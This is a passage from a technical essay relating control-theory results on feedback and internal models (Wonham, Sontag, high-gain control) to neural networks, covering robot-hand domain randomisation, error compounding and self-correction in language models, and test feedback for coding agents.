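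A rough calculation supports this diagnosis. The bins were 0.0143 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Over a week, gravity bends the path of a planet like the Earth about 0.0145 units, or one bin, away from a straight line. For a planet as far out as Jupiter, the bend is about 27 times smaller. The force is therefore almost invisible in any three successive weekly positions, and a network has to infer the orbit from a long history.

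Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences so that the network could tolerate its own errors. Given a long history of positions, their transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did. When they restricted the input to the most recent positions, the transformer developed representations of Newtonian forces. Part of the specification came from the researchers, who knew that the next position depends on only the last two when the time step is short.

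The ellipse is a reasonable model for this task because the simulations omitted the pull of planets on one another, and in such a system every closed orbit is an ellipse. A network that fits ellipses correctly could perform well on the whole class of simulated orbits. It would fail if the class grew to include planets that disturb each other's orbits, although the force law would still apply. Whether a network needs to model the force law depends on how wide a class of orbits it has to handle.

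### Training on a stated range of conditions

A developer can also specify a class in advance and train on samples from all of it. For the table of pushes, this might mean collecting examples from c = −5 to c = 5, which takes five times as many cells for the same accuracy but extends the data's range to include c = 3. Robotics researchers call this approach domain randomisation. The network trains in many simulated versions of its task, each with physical properties drawn at random from stated ranges.

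OpenAI's robot hand is an early and well-documented example. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a network entirely in simulation and then used it to control a real hand. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with one simulated environment. It repeatedly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the network there. The range widens if the network does well and narrows if it does badly. By the end of training for the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, the cube's width from 49 to 66 millimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

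The team compared methods on the simpler task of turning a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. With ranges set by hand, the network averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatically widened ranges and the same training time, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The simulated averages were almost equal, so they were a poor guide to which network would work better on the real hand. A network with much longer training and still wider ranges averaged 32 on the real hand. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials.

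The Rubik's cube was harder. The best network completed a full scramble, which the team treated as equivalent to solving the cube, in two of ten trials. It relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of the faces. With cameras alone, it never completed the sequence. It made several moves while the hand wore a rubber glove or had some fingers tied together, although training had included neither condition. The team did not measure its success rate in either condition.

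A good average over stated ranges does not guarantee good performance everywhere within them. If a network fails only when five independent properties are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, uniform sampling produces that combination on average once in 100,000 environments. Automatic randomisation deliberately tests the edge of one range at a time, so it does not target such combinations. The bound D/(1 + k), by contrast, covers the worst case without a search for it. The real hand may also differ from the simulations in ways that no range describes.

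The random walks in the taxi experiments had a similar effect to domain randomisation because they exposed the model to a much wider class of routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that the training data affected the quality of the models' maps most. They suggest adding more of the rare states in which a taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its destination.

### Whether the network identifies the disturbance

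A single fixed response is unlikely to suit both a light cube and a heavy one, so training across a range of conditions might lead a network to infer which conditions it is in. Some theorems show that a model of the environment can be derived from an agent that withstands enough shifts. The robot hand's network could in principle infer its conditions, because its memory carried information from one moment to the next.

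Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials. The network's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged about 4 seconds. Erasing the network's memory partway through a trial made the next flip slower, and later flips sped up again. Changing the simulated physics without erasing the memory also slowed the network and made it drop the cube more often for a while. After the researchers disabled a joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined. The network's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so any adaptation had to come from its memory.

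The team also trained small classifiers to read physical properties from the memory. Their accuracy on whether the cube was larger or smaller than average was barely better than chance at the start of a trial but later exceeded 80%. Accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50% to 60%, close to guessing. In the block task, networks trained on wider ranges stored more information about the block's size, as classifier accuracy rose from 68% for the narrowest ranges to 83% for wider ones.

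Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network stores size more reliably than mass because size matters more to the task. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that when the fingers grip the cube, their current positions reveal its size but give much less information about its mass. Some of the information about size may therefore come from the latest measurements rather than from anything the network has inferred over time.

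Once a thermostat with proportional control settles, its output is proportional to the draught. A classifier that read this output could recover the draught perfectly, even though the controller contains no internal model. Being able to read a disturbance from a system's activity is therefore weak evidence that the system contains a model of it.

The memory experiments are better evidence. Erasing the network's memory slowed its next flip, much as erasing the integral controller's memory would temporarily let the draught push the room off target. The proportional controller has no memory, so erasing its past would change nothing. Bin and colleagues note that the signals a controller must handle can include unknown constants in the plant, so a memory that settles on the size of the cube would be comparable to the integrator's memory of a constant draught. The experiments make it likely that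 the hand's network did something like this for some properties, but they don't establish which ones.

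## Correcting errors while the system runs

Suppose that a fault cuts the heater's strength to 0.8 of the value its designer assumed. The thermostat plant becomes

x' = −x + 0.8u + d

With d = 1, an open-loop canceller still sets u = −1. That push now cancels only 0.8 of the draught, so the room settles 0.2 from its target. Finer cells in the table of pushes don't help, because they only bring the push closer to −1.

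With a feedback gain of 99, the deviation settles at 1/(1 + 0.8 × 99), or about 0.0125, compared with 0.01 before the fault. The larger deviation raises the size of the push from 0.99 to 1.23, which makes up for most of the heater's lost strength. The controller has no variable for that strength, and nobody had to foresee the change. With integral action and k = c = 1, the memory settles at −1.25 and the deviation returns to zero.

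Feedback can correct this fault because it responds to the measured temperature, whatever the cause of the error. It still relies on the thermometer and on the heater warming rather than cooling, so it could not correct a fault that reversed the heater's effect.

### What a forward pass lacks

A forward pass, a single run of a network from input to output, has no measured error and no path by which such an error could change the next output. Later layers can correct earlier ones, as in OthelloGPT, but they do so before the network produces an output, so they cannot respond to that output's effects.

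A feedback loop needs a measured error and a path from the output back into the system. A network that sorts photographs of factory parts may make mistakes if the lamp above the conveyor belt turns yellow. An inspector who records those mistakes provides a measured error, but the network keeps making them until somebody retrains it. A language model that writes text has a path, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input, but nothing identifies which words are wrong.

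### Four ways to restore a loop

Deployed networks can regain a loop in several ways, which differ in where the error signal comes from and how long the correction lasts.

| Way | Error signal | Who or what supplies it | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | Unexpected measurements | Sensors | Changes that training prepared the network to track |
| Examples in the context | Difference between the network's answer and the one shown | Users, or records of earlier results | A misunderstood task or a changed rule, while the examples remain in the context |
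| Tools and tests | Failed tests, error messages, unexpected results | Programs that the network runs | Faults that the tool or test can detect |
| Weight updates during use | Loss on new data | Users, sensors or automatic scoring | Lasting changes that the new data reveal |

Recurrent state is memory that a network carries from one step to the next, like the integral controller's z or the memory of the robot hand's network.

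A language model can adapt without changing its weights by using examples in its context, the text it receives as input. Suppose the context records that after a push of −1, the room settled 0.2 above its target. The heater may have weakened to 0.8, or the draught may have grown to 1.2. Proportional feedback does not have to identify which change occurred, but the model's next push depends on it. If the model corrects for a stronger draught, its next push is −1.2 and the room settles 0.04 above the target. If the heater and draught stay constant, the two results fit only a heater strength of 0.8 and a draught of 1, so the third push can be −1.25.

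Weight updates can preserve a correction after the examples that produced it are gone. Suppose the canceller is a network with one weight, u = −wc, where c is the draught sensor's reading, and the measured deviation is added to w after each trial at c = 1. The weight rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, approaching 1.25, and each update cuts the deviation by 80%. If the draught then halves, the network's next push is almost exactly right, whereas the integral controller's memory would first have to move from −1.25 to −0.625.

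### A learner with a guarantee

Some control designs combine this kind of learning with a proof about the final error. In 2019, Bin and colleagues proposed an adaptive regulator for nonlinear plants that fits its internal model while it runs. A filter keeps a running summary of past control signals, and an identifier periodically fits a function that predicts the current control signal from that summary. An observer estimates the disturbance by combining the fitted model's prediction with corrections from the measured output, and the regulator uses this estimate to cancel the disturbance.

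If the observer's gain is high enough, the theorem gives

final error ≤ α × final prediction error

where α is a constant and the prediction error is that of the best model available to the identifier. If the right model is among the candidates, the error tends to zero. If none of the candidates is any good, raising the observer's gain still brings the error within any chosen tolerance, though it also amplifies noise.

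In a simulation, the regulator had to make a nonlinear oscillator follow a triangular wave without knowing the wave's frequency or one of the oscillator's parameters. Compared with no internal model, a linear model with 6 terms reduced the error by a factor of more than 15. Adding cubic terms, for 62 terms in all, reduced the maximum error by a factor of more than 120, and adding fifth-order terms, for 314, reduced it by a factor of more than 200. The larger models took longer to settle because they had more parameters to estimate. As with adding oscillators, the added capacity reduced the error by improving the controller's internal model.

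In imitation learning, errors can compound even when a policy fits the expert's records well. The regulator's bound avoids this problem because it uses the prediction error on the signals needed for perfect control, and the identifier keeps refitting its model to data from the running loop. The guarantee requires a minimum-phase plant and a rough estimate of the control's effect. For a heater with an assumed strength of 1, the true strength must lie in a known range strictly between 0 and 2, so the guarantee can cover the weakened heater but not a reversed one.

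### When earlier mistakes become input

No comparable theorem covers a language model that reads its own earlier output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested such models on a long but easy task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

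If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without a mistake is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make a model reliable on much longer tasks. In the experiments, however, accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

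To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it has the same source as learning from examples in the context, because in both cases the model continues the pattern it has been given.

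Self-conditioning is positive feedback, because a model's past mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Suppose a model makes mistakes 2% of the time after an error-free history, and that this rate rises by half the share of mistakes so far. The share f then settles where f = 0.02 + 0.5f, which gives 4%, double the original rate. Proportional feedback with gain k instead divides the deviation by 1 + k.

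Larger models completed more turns, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history contained no mistakes. They still got worse as the share of mistakes in the history rose. Greater capacity therefore reduced the mistakes the models made on their own but did not stop earlier mistakes from causing later ones.

Reasoning before each answer made more difference. In Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to do this, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, and they also observed that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Their measure counts a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly,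 even if that total was wrong, so the result does not show that these models repair old mistakes.

Removing older turns from the context also helped. Asking models to check their previous totals improved the early accuracy of Gemma 3 models, but the checks used up the context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing because they often made errors in the checking itself. The remedies that worked appear to have reduced the influence of earlier mistakes without measuring those mistakes.

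The running-total task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates depend on how they interpreted the annotations.

Even an explicit error message may not stop a model from repeating a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small language models that had just made a failed call to a software tool. With the failed call and its error message in the context, all six models tested became more likely to write the same call again. When they always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the context. The content of the error message had a small effect, which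 helped in some environments and not in others.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Intrinsic self-correction is revision in which a model receives no outside information about its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) describe discouraging results from influential studies in 2023 and 2024. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way, and Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that earlier work had overstated the benefits.

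Stav and colleagues' own results depend strongly on the task. One task they gave five models was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which requires assigning true or false to each variable so that a formula holds. Such an assignment can be hard to find but is easy to check. One round of revision removed about 66% of the models' errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

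When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. Across the reasoning tasks, revision helped more where answers were easier to verify. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, the formula specifies the target, so the model can measure its error by checking its answer against the formula.

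A short calculation shows what repeated revision could achieve. Let s be the probability that a revision spoils a right answer and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. If these stay constant, accuracy settles where the two kinds of change balance, at

r/(r + s)

Stav and colleagues' figures give r ≈ 0.20 and s ≈ 0.38 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice questions, so the limit is 34%. For DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT, r ≈ 0.68 and s ≈ 0.005, so the limit is about 99%. These limits assume that r and s stay constant across rounds, but the study tested only one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also derives an upper limit for intrinsic self-correction and reports that it is not very high in practice. A perfect outside verifier would stop the model from spoiling right answers. That would make s zero and raise the limit to 100%, as long as the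 model repairs some wrong answers.

Models may also fail to use knowledge they have. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in text from someone else, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that prompting with the word "Wait" can trigger the missing corrections, and that when self-correction succeeds, the signal usually comes from outside the model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark with more favourable results, finds significant gains from correction both with and without outside sources, but the gains are more stable with them.

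*CyberCorrect* (2026) describes self-correction as a feedback loop, with an error detector as the sensor and a repair prompt as the control input. The detector doesn't have access to the right answer, so it can only estimate the error.

How much a true error signal could help depends on the process it corrects. *Closing the Loop* (2026) analyses forecasts in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. In the one-variable case, if each step multiplies the previous error by a, adding the true error as a correction changes the factor to a − 1. With a = 1.05, an error that would have grown by 5% per step instead shrinks to a twentieth of its size at each step. With a = 2.5, the error still grows, and with a = 0.2, the new factor is −0.8, so the error fades more slowly than it would without the correction. The calculation is idealised because a forecaster does not know the true error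 until the predicted date arrives.

### Feedback from users and tests

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured the value of outside feedback by planting errors in good answers, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition. Models then revised the answers with or without simulated user comments. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without comments and 95.6% with them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without comments and 77.9% with them. On problems that real users had raised in conversation, feedback increased Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

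Another language model classified each problem as fixed or not fixed. Its labels agreed well with human annotations on the planted errors but poorly on the real conversations, so the results for the real conversations are less certain. Some of the comments also explained how to fix the error, so they gave more information than a thermometer reading does.

The study also suggests that a language model is a poor substitute for the user. On some real problems, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded only with feedback. When a stronger model compared the revisions made with and without feedback on those problems, it preferred the successful one only 34% of the time.

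For software, tests can supply the error signal. In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent (a language model that acts through software tools) wrote a test from a bug report, and another repaired the code. The repair agent saw the test's results but could not change the test. The table gives the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

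| Source of the test | GPT-5.6 repairs | Qwen-3.5-35B repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 81.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | not reported | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | 89.7% | 69.4% |

Qwen's own tests made its repairs worse. Only 22.2% of them failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. Feedback from a bad test steers the repair toward the wrong target, just as a thermometer that reads half a degree too high makes a thermostat hold the wrong temperature. Tao and colleagues then trained separate copies of Qwen to write tests and to repair code. The share of tests that met both conditions rose to 62.2%, and the two copies together solved 72.6% of the problems.

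If a single agent writes both the repair and the test, one oversight can cause errors in both. For example, an agent that forgets about empty lists may write a faulty repair and then a test that doesn't include one. Separate agents reduce this risk but can still misread the bug report in the same way. A test may also cover too little. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, generated tests raised GPT-5.6's score by only 0.7 points, while the hidden tests raised it by 11.8.

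Running the code still seems to give a model more useful information than showing it the code again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small code models that saw their failed program again did worse than models that made a fresh attempt. The useful information came from the program's test results.

An agent may also not use the feedback available to it. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports that commercial coding agents changed their code after running it in 49.2% of cases (67.5% for Claude Code and 31% for Codex). Some of the unchanged code was probably already correct, so this does not measure how often the agents ignored useful feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) studies that problem more directly and finds that models tend not to fully incorporate outside feedback. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including the models' confidence, but did not find the cause.

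The third difference between gain and capacity therefore holds for a single forward pass, which cannot respond to the weakened heater, but only partly for an agent with tools. If the agent can read the room's thermometer, it can notice that a push of −1 no longer works and try a larger one. But a proportional controller's formula fixes how it responds to an error, while an agent may respond correctly, do nothing or repeat the mistake.

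Nobody has yet found a bound for such an agent comparable to the one for the adaptive regulator. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, identifies the field's main open problem as bounding the model's error and using that bound to analyze stability. In the systems it covers, the language model has a slow supervisory role, and a conventional controller underneath keeps the plant stable.

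## Which control-theory results on internal models still apply

The theorems behind the internal model principle have conditions besides exactness, which step 3 of the comparison treats as the reason a controller needs an internal model. High-gain controllers and trained networks both fail to meet some of these other conditions.

### Wonham's abstract theorem

Wonham proves the principle using only sets and functions. The exosystem, plant and controller form one system that moves from state to state in discrete steps. Some of its states count as on target, usually those in which the tracking error is zero. The theorem has four conditions:

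1. Internal stability: from any starting point, the whole system settles into a set of states that match the exosystem's states one to one. The exosystem's state then determines the states of the plant and the controller.
2. Perfect regulation: all of these settled states are on target.
3. Error feedback: while the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
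4. Detectability: while regulation is perfect, the sequence of controller states is enough to work out the exosystem's state.

Under these conditions, the controller contains a faithful copy of the exosystem. Each exosystem state has its own controller state, and these controller states change in the same way as the exosystem states.

Engineers normally use "error feedback" for a controller that receives the difference between the target and the output. Wonham's condition that the controller is autonomous when the error is zero follows from this definition, because a controller that receives only the error then has no input and must run by itself.

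A small example satisfies all four conditions. Let the draught d alternate between 1 and −1, and let the room respond within one step, so that its deviation is x = d + u. The controller stores a number m, either 1 or −1, and applies u = −m. If x = 0, it reverses the sign of m for the next step. Otherwise it keeps m the same.

Suppose the draught d = 1 and m = −1 at the start, so the deviation x = 2. The controller keeps m = −1 while d changes to −1, and x becomes zero. From then on, m and d change sign together. While the deviation is zero, the controller follows the rule "m becomes −m", which is a copy of the exosystem's rule, "d becomes −d".

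In the general proof, the settled states are all on target, so the controller runs by itself once the system has settled. If two different exosystem states went with the same controller state, the controller would behave identically in both cases forever. Its states could then never be used to tell the two exosystem states apart, which would violate detectability.

A reader commenting on *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, suggests that the theorem simply assumes its conclusion. The author replies, "That sounds about right", and adds that the interesting claim is that the assumptions hold for real controllers doing their job. The proof is short, which supports the view that the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Whether the theorem applies to a given system therefore depends on whether the system meets those assumptions.

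### High gain and autonomy

The proportional controller u = −kx fails the condition of perfect regulation, because a constant draught d leaves a deviation of d/(1 + k).

Widening the target makes perfect regulation possible, but autonomy then fails. If the gain is 9 and draughts never exceed 1 in size, the room ends up within 0.1 of its setting, so regulation is perfect if every temperature in that band counts as on target. However, the controller pushes with −0.45 at a deviation of 0.05 and with 0.45 at a deviation of −0.05. Both temperatures are on target, yet the controller's next push still depends on the thermometer reading.

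In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the same point about noise. They call autonomy a strong assumption that many control strategies violate. If the target includes a margin for error and noise disturbs the system, an error-feedback controller must react to the noise to stay within the margin.

A proportional controller has no memory, so if the push does not count as part of its state, it has only one internal state, which never changes. Autonomy then holds trivially, but detectability fails because that state carries no information about the draught. The theorem therefore does not apply, whether or not the push counts as part of the state.

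The result is different for a controller that actually ignores the temperature inside the band. Suppose it holds its push constant whenever the deviation is at most 0.1, and the draught is 0.8. On the original thermostat plant, the room drifts towards u + d, so it can stay in the band only if the push is between −0.9 and −0.7. The controller must therefore store a value close to −0.8, the push that cancels the draught. If the draught were a slow, large oscillation, the controller would have to produce a similar oscillation by itself.

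Step 3 therefore needs a correction. Tolerating some error removes the need for a model only if the controller keeps responding to errors within the tolerance. If it stops responding to those errors, it needs an approximate model, even though its error never has to reach zero.

Autonomy also makes exact internal models hard to use. Nothing corrects an autonomous copy while it runs, so its parameters have to be right. If a disturbance has a frequency of 1 radian per second and the controller's oscillator runs uncorrected at 1.01, they are half a cycle out of phase after 314 seconds, and the controller then adds to the disturbance. Integral action avoids this because its model of a constant has no parameter to set.

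In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) regard this need for calibration as the main obstacle to using regulation theory more widely. They propose relaxing the goal in a different way from practical regulation. A controller would have to get only certain events right, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through its lowest point, and could let the rest of the motion vary.

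Their main inspiration is a 1995 experiment in which researchers stimulated the same neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, the neuron fired rhythmically, but after the first few spikes the timing differed from trial to trial. When the researchers repeated an identical fluctuating current, the spikes came at nearly the same times in every trial. Nothing corrects the timing of a self-sustaining rhythm when it drifts, but a system that rests until an input triggers it can follow that input reliably.

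Sepulchre and colleagues say that no theory of event regulation exists yet. The generators they propose depend on outside triggers, so they are not autonomous, and Wonham's proof would not apply to them directly.

### Deriving autonomy from robustness

In a second result, Wonham derives error feedback instead of assuming it. The result requires internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability to hold even when the parameters of the exosystem, plant and controller change. These changes must also be "rich" enough to move the plant through all its possible states, and the exosystem's signal through all its possible values, while the controller's required next state stays the same.

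If the required next state stays the same while everything outside the controller changes, the controller cannot be using outside information to determine it. The controller is therefore autonomous on target, and by the first theorem it contains a copy of the exosystem.

This result is closer to Francis and Wonham's original principle, and its premise is more demanding. A high-gain controller does not meet that premise, because its error does not vanish even for one plant. The impossibility result that Bin and colleagues report implies that, for nonlinear plants, no finite-dimensional controller meets such a premise if the plant can change in completely arbitrary ways.

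### Sontag's theorem

In biology, it is often unclear which part of an organism is the plant and which is the controller. Robustness is also hard to test. To apply the Francis–Wonham theory to the bacterium *E. coli*, a biologist would have to know that it still adapts perfectly when arbitrary direct connections link the chemicals outside it to the signals that control its motors. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag proves a theorem that assumes neither robustness nor a division into plant and controller.

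Some extra condition is necessary, because a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly without a model of anything. Sontag requires signal detection, meaning that the output must reflect sudden changes in the input. More precisely, the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the input appears, called the relative degree, must be the same in every state, and the input's coefficient in that derivative must never be zero.

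The thermostat plant has a relative degree of 1. In x' = −x + u + d, the draught appears in the first derivative of the temperature with a coefficient of 1, so if the draught jumps by 0.5, the temperature's rate of change jumps by 0.5.

The theorem concerns disturbances generated by an exosystem that keeps returning close to its starting state. These include constants and sinusoids but not an ever-growing draught. If a system detects these disturbances and its output tends to zero for all of them, it contains a subsystem that takes only that output as its input and can generate every disturbance in the class while the output is zero.

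For linear systems, a division of polynomials reveals the subsystem. With integral action, the thermostat's response to a draught has the transfer function

S(s) = s/(s² + (1 + k)s + c)

which is zero at s = 0, so constant draughts have no lasting effect. Dividing the denominator by the numerator gives

s² + (1 + k)s + c = (s + 1 + k)s + c

and the relation between draught and temperature becomes

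x = (d − (c/s)x)/(s + 1 + k)

The term c/s is an integrator fed by the temperature. Sontag shows that, in general, whatever makes the response zero for a class of signals reappears as a generator of those signals in a feedback path. Under proportional control, the transfer function is 1/(s + 1 + k), which has no zero, so the division produces no such generator.

A high-gain controller detects draughts but never brings its error to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nonlinear systems must also satisfy two technical conditions, one of which Sontag calls quite strong. Under weaker conditions, the result may hold only near a given state, or the model may need derivatives of the output as well as the output.

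### The approximate theorem

An extension of Sontag's result seems to be a bigger problem for the comparison, because it allows some error. *An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) proved that approximate regulation with signal detection implies an approximate internal model.

The theorem concerns a family of systems with a parameter ε:

x' = f(x, ε) + g(x, ε)d, y = h(x, ε)

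where x now stands for all the system's variables, d is the input and y is the output. The functions f, g and h must be smooth, and the relative degree must exist and be the same for every ε. The output and its derivatives, up to the order of the relative degree, must eventually be no larger than a constant times ε. The family then contains a subsystem, fed by the output, that can reproduce each input to within an error of order ε.

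*E. coli*, for example, swims towards chemicals that attract it by responding to changes in their concentration. When the concentration jumps, the activity of the bacterium's receptors changes and then returns to its usual level, so the bacterium can detect another change.

In the model, y is proportional to the difference between the usual activity and the current activity. Let B be the total concentration of receptors in a form that can be active. An enzyme called CheB removes active receptors from this pool. If it removes receptors at the same rate whether or not they are bound to the attractant, then

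B' = y

so B is an integrator, and the activity returns exactly to its usual level. If the two rates differ by ε, the equation becomes

B' = y − qεb

where b is the concentration of bound receptors and q is a constant. At rest, y = qεb, so a small error remains and the integrator is only approximate. Signal detection holds unless bound and unbound receptors are equally likely to be active, in which case the attractant would not affect activity in the first place.

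The theorem does not apply to high gain, even though the thermostat's deviation, εd/(1 + ε) with ε = 1/k, is also of order ε. The proportional controller has no memory that could reproduce the draught, because the room's temperature is the system's only variable and is already the output. The thermostat must therefore violate some condition of the theorem.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate their theorem with bacteria, not high-gain control, so the check below is a new calculation from their definitions. Substituting k = 1/ε into the thermostat's equation gives

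x' = −(1 + 1/ε)x + d

The coefficient of x grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the equation is not smooth there. Measuring time in units of ε, with τ = t/ε, removes this problem:

dx/dτ = −(1 + ε)x + εd

Now everything is smooth, but the draught's coefficient is ε. The relative degree is 1 for every positive ε and does not exist at ε = 0, where the draught has no effect, so signal detection fails. Measuring the deviation in units of ε as well, with X = x/ε, restores detection:

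dX/dτ = −(1 + ε)X + d

But X settles near d instead of near zero, so the output is no longer small. Each way of writing the equation violates a different condition.

The leaky memory introduced earlier satisfies the theorem. With k = c = 1 and z' = −εz − x, the equations are smooth at ε = 0 and the draught's coefficient is always 1. For a constant draught d, the deviation settles at εd/(1 + 2ε), and −z settles at d/(1 + 2ε). If ε = 0.01 and d = 1, the deviation is 0.0098 and the memory represents the draught as 0.98.

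A proportional controller with a gain of 101 leaves the same deviation, 0.0098, without representing the draught in any memory, so the size of the error alone does not show whether a controller contains a model. The theorem describes how controllers within a family change as their error shrinks, and these two controllers belong to different families.

Most neural networks do not belong to a family that the theorem covers. When a developer replaces a network with one ten times larger, the number of variables changes, and no smooth parameter connects the two. A series of larger and larger networks therefore does not meet the theorem's conditions, even if the loss approaches zero.

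### Open-loop networks

A network that labels photographs controls nothing over time, so these theorems do not apply to it. A better test is a network that reads the outdoor sensor c, which equals the draught, and has learned the push u = −c. The room's temperature then obeys

x' = −x − d + d = −x

and the deviation vanishes for every draught. This network regulates perfectly, has no memory and contains no internal model.

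Wonham's first theorem does not apply to the open-loop canceller because the canceller is not autonomous on target. Its push has to change whenever the draught does, even when the room's temperature is exactly right. Sontag's theorem does not apply either, because the draught no longer appears in the equation for x, so the temperature cannot reflect changes in it. Sontag's example of a system whose output is zero for every input is therefore more than a technicality, since an ideal open-loop canceller behaves this way once the room has settled.

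A slightly inaccurate network escapes the approximate theorem as well. If it has learned u = −(1 − ε)c, then

x' = −x + εd

The error is of order ε, but the draught's coefficient is zero at ε = 0. This equation is the same as the one for high gain in rescaled time, apart from the factor of 1 + ε. The comparison between gain and network capacity therefore has some mathematical basis. Both systems reduce the error by weakening the draught's effect on the temperature, and neither has to generate the draught internally.

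Wonham's second result does limit the network. If the heater has strength b, holding the room on target requires u = −d/b. A network that reads only c outputs the same u whatever b is, so it can be exactly right for at most one heater strength. Adding parameters does not help, because the network still gets no information about b.

Memory does not help either, unless at least one of the network's inputs depends on the heater. Suppose a network with memory ignores its inputs and replays a stored oscillation. It is always autonomous, so it meets Wonham's formal condition of error feedback. But if it starts out of phase with the draught, it stays out of phase, and internal stability fails. Even if it starts in phase, there is still an error if the heater weakens.

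Wonham's result rules out only perfect regulation, which high gain does not achieve either. A weakened heater causes a much larger error under open-loop control than under high gain, but this follows from the equations of the particular plant, not from Wonham's result.

### What counts as a model

Meeting the conditions may also show less than it seems to. To show how permissive the principle's definition of a model is, *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* treats a bicycle's suspension spring as the controller and the ground under the front wheel as the exosystem. The bicycle counts as on target when the ground is level.

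Each ground height gives the spring a different length. In the example, the slope of the ground halves at each step until it falls below a threshold and becomes zero, so the bicycle eventually reaches level ground and stays there. All four of Wonham's conditions hold, and the spring counts as a model of the terrain. But the spring contains information about the ground only because the ground is pressing on it at that moment, so it couldn't be used to predict the terrain if someone took it off the bicycle.

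The same objection applies to high gain. Once the thermostat has settled under proportional control, its push is −kd/(1 + k), which differs for every draught. If the target contained only these settled states, instead of the whole band around zero, each push would determine the next and correspond one to one with the draught. The controller would then satisfy the definition of a model. Whether the principle covers high gain therefore depends partly on how one defines the target.

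A stricter definition could require a controller to keep working when the environment no longer affects it. The paper therefore adds an example in which the "controller" is a rock on a beach. Waves arrive at regular intervals and alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. Later waves never move the rock, but its radioactivity changes predictably and serves as a clock.

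The rock's position records the first wave, and its radioactivity shows how much time has passed. Together they are enough to work out the height of every later wave. If we group the rock's states by the corresponding wave height, the groups alternate as the waves do. The rock therefore meets the definition of a model, even though it controls nothing and its match with the waves is not used for anything.

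This grouping is an example of coarse-graining, or treating several detailed states as one. *The Internal Model Principle* summarises the theorem as saying that if two systems evolve together and one of them is autonomous, they have the same structure at some level of coarse-graining. The rock example shows that this shared structure may tell us little if we can choose the grouping after seeing the environment.

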